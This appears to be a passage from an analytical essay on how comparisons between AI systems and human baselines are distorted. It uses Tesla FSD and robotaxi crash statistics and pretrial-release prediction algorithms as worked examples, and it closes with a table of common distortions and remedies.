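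Cars often need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the human count included many crashes that Tesla would have left out of its own. Tesla says it considered three federal sources for the human count. It thought the record of fatal crashes was too narrow and the main sample of police-reported crashes was too broad, since about 72% of those involve only property damage. It chose the third, a sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, as the closest match to its own "major collisions".

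The database was a sensible choice, but it also records whether airbags deployed. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician for the federal road safety regulator, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. The multiple fell from ten to about three. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed.

Most of the remaining mismatches also make Tesla look better. Its cars are 4.1 years old on average, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old and more likely to lack automatic emergency braking. This age gap probably matters less than the airbag error, because in the insurance comparison with Waymo, people driving newer cars had only about 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general.

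Tesla may also miss some of its own crashes. It counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or during the five seconds before. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires reports if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineer Phil Koopman points out that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. He also knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said the car was too badly damaged to send any data.

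Unreported human crashes are one mismatch that works against Tesla, because they make the human crash rate look lower than it is. The effect is probably small here, since a crash that needs a tow truck is less likely to go unreported than a scraped bumper.

### Recomputing the multiple

In November 2025 Tesla stopped including Autopilot, whose highway miles had improved the result, but it still compared crashes that deployed airbags with crashes that required a tow truck. Its later figures, reported in The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping*, are one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which is about eight times as many miles per collision with FSD.

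Chance has almost no effect here. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, so the 95% interval for the FSD rate extends only about 7% either side of the estimate. That precision doesn't correct a mismatch between the FSD rate and the human baseline.

The type of road matters more. According to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, roads other than highways accounted for 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. Tesla has estimated that the average US driver goes 1.5 million miles between major collisions on highways and 505,000 miles elsewhere. With 42% of miles off the highway, that driver would go

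1 / (0.58/1.5 + 0.42/0.505) = 0.82 million miles

between major collisions. With 36% off the highway, the distance would be 0.88 million. Using these figures in place of 660,000 reduces the multiple from eight to between 6.0 and 6.5. If Benedetti's correction for airbags still applies, it falls to about two.

| Comparison | Distance between major collisions with FSD, as a multiple of the baseline |
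|---|---|
| Tesla's 2025 claim, which included Autopilot | 10 |
| The same, with airbag crashes on both sides | About 3 |
| Tesla's 2026 figures for FSD alone | 8 |
| The same, weighted for the roads where people use FSD | 6.0 to 6.5 |
| The same, with the airbag correction as well | About 2 |
| Against manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 1.7 to 3.2 |

The weighted rows are rough, partly because they combine figures from different months. The federal databases also don't divide crashes by road type the way Tesla does, so Tesla took the split between highways and other roads from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the national average. Its "US average" for city streets therefore depends partly on data from Tesla owners.

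A change in the mix of roads can also make FSD appear to be getting worse. By Tesla's estimates, an average driver whose share of off-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% would have about 7% more major collisions per mile without driving any worse. Motorhead interprets a recent rise in FSD crashes as a deterioration, but this shift would account for part of any rise in the overall rate.

### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

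Tesla regards the comparison in the table's last row as "the most direct and statistically valid". It compares cars using FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. Both groups are fairly new cars, which removes most of the age gap, and Tesla detects their crashes in the same way, which removes the airbag mismatch. Crashes that destroy the car's communications should be missing from both groups.

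Tesla's *Article 39*, part of its evidence for European approval, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions and 48% to 59% fewer minor ones with FSD than in these manually driven cars. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the company's figure for Europe alone as 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles. Koopman calculated a multiple of 1.8 for North American highways from the November 2025 figures. These benefits are large if real, but none is close to tenfold.

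The main weakness of Tesla's comparison is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Suppose they have one crash per million miles in easy conditions and five in hard ones, whether or not FSD is on. If 90% of FSD miles and 60% of manual miles are easy, the crash rates will be 1.4 per million miles with FSD and 2.6 without it. FSD will seem to prevent 46% of crashes even though it prevents none, and 46% is within Tesla's range for major collisions. Tesla separates its results by class of road, which should remove part of the effect, but glare or heavy rain can make any road harder. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers or live near better roads.

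The five-second window distorts this comparison more than the national one if Tesla counts later crashes as manual ones. Suppose FSD has 100 crashes and manual driving has 200 over the same distance, and 20 of the manual crashes happened between 5 and 30 seconds after the driver switched FSD off. Counting those 20 as FSD crashes gives 120 and 180, so the reduction falls from 50% to 33%. The longer window would also attribute to FSD some crashes that the driver caused alone, so Tesla could publish both results. It could also make FSD unavailable on a random selection of trips by willing owners, so that easy miles don't skew the comparison.

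Even a perfect experiment of that kind would measure the car and driver together. Suppose FSD alone would have a major collision every 530,000 miles, and its drivers prevent nine out of ten of them. The published result would be one per 5.3 million miles, exactly Tesla's figure, although the software alone would do worse than the US average Tesla gives, one per 660,000 miles. The data can support a claim that people drive more safely with FSD than without it, but they can't show that FSD drives better than people or what would happen if the driver fell asleep.

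### The claim that robotaxis crash nine times as often

Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crash reports over about 500,000 miles by November. It compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for US drivers and concluded that the robotaxis crashed nine times as often.

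The human figure is too low for two reasons, which makes the robotaxis look worse. First, it appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. The robotaxis' rate of 18 per million miles is 5.5 times the US rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Second, the human figure leaves out crashes that people don't report to the police. Electrek acknowledges this in its article and gives a rough figure of one human crash per 200,000 miles with unreported crashes included, which lowers the multiple to 3.6.

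By February 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported that this was nearly four times the rate of human drivers, using Tesla's own figure for how often people crash. That figure must be Tesla's estimate for minor collisions, because its estimate for major ones would make the multiple much larger. Tesla derives the minor figure from the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars, so the critics' baseline has some of the same faults as the company's.

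A fairer method is to count only police-reportable crashes, which made up 22% of the automated-vehicle incidents in the IIHS study. Applying that share to Tesla gives

14 / 0.8 = 17.5 incidents per million miles

17.5 × 0.22 = 3.8 police-reportable crashes per million miles

Human drivers in Austin had 3.5, so the robotaxis' rate would be about 10% higher, a long way from nine times.

The result is uncertain because the 22% comes from other companies' fleets. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, the share was 18% for Waymo and 35% for Cruise, which would put Tesla's rate between 3.2 and 6.2 per million. The incidents in that study also date from before NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage, so a larger share of the reports filed since then should be serious enough for the police. If so, using 22% understates Tesla's rate.

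Two other problems make Tesla look too bad. Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents off public roads when they calculated their 22%, but three of Tesla's 14 happened in parking lots or at the entrance to one. Leaving out those three lowers the estimate from 3.8 to 3.0. The mileage may also be incomplete, since Grzelewski describes the 800,000 as paid miles, while at least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger aboard. If the total leaves out miles driven between fares, the true crash rate is lower.

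Chance matters far more for the robotaxis than it did for FSD. Twenty-two percent of the 14 crashes is about three, and a count of three has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the 22% is exact, the robotaxis' rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the human rate to three times it.

### Reading the crash reports

Analysts no longer need to borrow the 22%, because Tesla has published its descriptions of the crashes, which it withheld as confidential until May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In the 17 incidents up to March 2026, for example, a pedicab clipped the mirror of a stopped car, a dog ran into the road and then ran off, and a robotaxi backed into a pole at 1 mph. The Tesla was stationary in six of the 17. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) notes that two reports originally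 recorded an airbag deployment or a tow, and that Tesla later corrected them.

Of the first 14 crashes, the clearest candidate for a police report is one in which an SUV hit a robotaxi from behind and the safety monitor later sought medical attention. Three more are arguable: another SUV that rolled into a robotaxi at a red light, a city bus that scraped one, and a crash into a metal fence that caused a minor injury. One to four crashes in 800,000 miles is 1.3 to 5.0 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 3.5. Using the crash descriptions gives much the same answer as using the borrowed percentage and requires one fewer assumption.

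These figures are a poor guide to the AI alone, because the safety monitors could intervene and nobody has published how many crashes they prevented. People also caused some of the crashes. A remote operator was driving the car that hit the fence, having taken over because it wouldn't move, and another remote operator later drove into a construction barricade. Blaming the software for the steering would be unfair, but leaving these crashes out of the record would hide the fact that the software had got stuck.

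Tesla began running cars without monitors in January 2026. Motorhead counts 24 incidents in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September, or about 12 per million. If 22% of those were police-reportable, the rate would be 2.6 per million, somewhat below the human rate in Austin. That estimate is based on about five crashes, too few to show that the cars are safer than people. The raw count doesn't support the newsletter's title either.

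In July 2026, Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead's figures include three driverless incidents a month from May to July, so "notable" presumably excludes minor ones. Human drivers in Austin would have about 1.3 police-reported crashes over that distance and would have none about 27% of the time, so an ordinary human driver could easily have matched Tesla's record.

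The Next Web's article also compares FSD's 5.3 million miles between crashes with the robotaxis' 57,000, a ratio of more than 90. But the first figure is based on roughly the crashes that set off an airbag, while the second is based on every incident Tesla reported, including clipped mirrors. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that the car becomes more dangerous when its owner isn't supervising it.

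Better public data would make it much easier to audit published baselines. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators ask the regulator to make companies report their miles and numbers of vehicles, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA regards its reporting system as an early warning of defects, which explains why the system lacks the mileage and vehicle counts needed to calculate rates. But companies use safety statistics in their advertising, so the senators have a good case.

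### When human decisions hide the outcome

Some distortions remain even when both sides use the same definitions. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial is partly predicting whether that person will come back to court, but the court finds out only if the judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses this as the selective labels problem, where a label is the true outcome that a model learns to predict.

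Suppose 100 young defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 50 whose families have come to court to support them, and five of those, or 10%, fail to return. The other 50 go to jail, and 20 of them would have failed to return if released. An algorithm trained only on the files and the known outcomes will estimate everyone's risk at 10%. It will recommend releasing all 100 and predict ten failures, when there would be 25. The judge's decisions will look needlessly harsh because the data don't show the failures that jailing prevented.

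Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem with records from New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges in a way that is close to random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. This makes a fairer test possible, which works as follows with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court.
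2. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 fail to return.
3. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and picks the ten riskiest to jail. Six of those ten are among the 18 who failed to return.
4. The algorithm's remaining 80 therefore include 12 failures, compared with the strict judge's 14.

In this test, the algorithm releases only people whom the lenient judge also released, so no outcome is missing. The test can show that an algorithm is better at choosing which extra people to jail, but not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges jailed.

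The study's best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm cut failures to appear in court, which the paper calls crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no rise in failures to appear. Both results involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. They checked how far the results depended on the assumption that the two groups would behave alike, but the estimates are still less secure than the comparison between judges.

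The comparison between judges works best if lenient and strict judges are equally good at spotting risk and differ only in how much of it they accept. If the lenient judges are unusually good at choosing whom to release, the people they release will be safer than their records suggest, and the algorithm will start from a better group than the strict judges' decisions would have produced.

Critics also object that prediction is only part of a judge's job. A judge may care more about violent crime than about a missed court date, or may want to keep a parent out of jail. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this difficulty, and reported that their algorithm could reduce racial disparities and every category of crime they examined. This only partly answers the objection, because judges may also have aims that datasets don't record. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the algorithm,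 but real judges can overrule it.

An algorithm could plausibly do better because it is consistent. Mullainathan and a co-author of the study wrote in a later paper that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. A fixed algorithm doesn't, but its consistency helps only if its scores are good, because it can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

*Psychological AI* describes COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, as no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. But Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the result depends on how researchers test people. When they copied the conditions of the original experiment, laypeople and algorithms did about equally well at predicting who would reoffend. On three other datasets, the algorithms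 did better.

The gap between algorithms and people was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges don't get such immediate feedback either, so the original experiment, which gave it, probably set the baseline too high for a claim about courts. Algorithms also beat people when both had more information about each defendant. But the lower human scores also came from laypeople, so they can't stand in for judges' scores.

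If no lenient judges are available for comparison, an auditor has three other options. The first is to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that experts were right whenever they consistently agreed, an approach that *Learning under selective labels* explores. This can help train a model, but it is a bad way to test whether the model beats the experts, because it counts their shared mistakes as correct. The second is to decide some borderline cases at random, where the law and ethics allow it. The third is to report the best and worst possible results. If an algorithm would release 100 people whom judges jailed, the auditor can calculate the result as if all of them had returned to court and then as if none had. The range may be too wide to show whether the algorithm does better than the judges, but narrowing it would require guessing the missing outcomes.

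### Common distortions

| Distortion | Effect on how the AI looks | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides count different outcomes | Better or worse | "Crash" or "error" has two definitions | Recount both sides under one definition |
| Human errors go unreported | Worse | Human data come only from police reports or complaints | Add an estimate of the missing errors, or remove minor AI errors |
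| AI errors go missing | Better | The developer uses a short time window or only automatic reports | Use a longer window and outside records |
| Roads, patients or cases differ | Better or worse | The human figure is a single national average | Weight the human data to match the AI's cases |
| Users choose when to switch the AI on | Better | The AI handles mostly easy cases | Randomise when it is available |
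| People help the AI | Better | A supervisor or remote operator can step in | Credit the team, and test the AI alone |
| People have old or missing tools | Better | The baseline uses old cars, or doctors without references | Test people with the tools they would really have |
| Participants make little effort | Better | Pay doesn't depend on results, and many answers are blank | Pay for correct answers |
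| The best person or a group vote stands for everyone | Worse | The report doesn't say how many people took the test | Publish the average and the spread |
| Human decisions hide outcomes | Often better | Results exist only for people who were released, treated or approved | Compare lenient and strict decision-makers, or report the extremes |
| There are very few events | Better or worse | The claim has no confidence interval | Calculate one from the counts |
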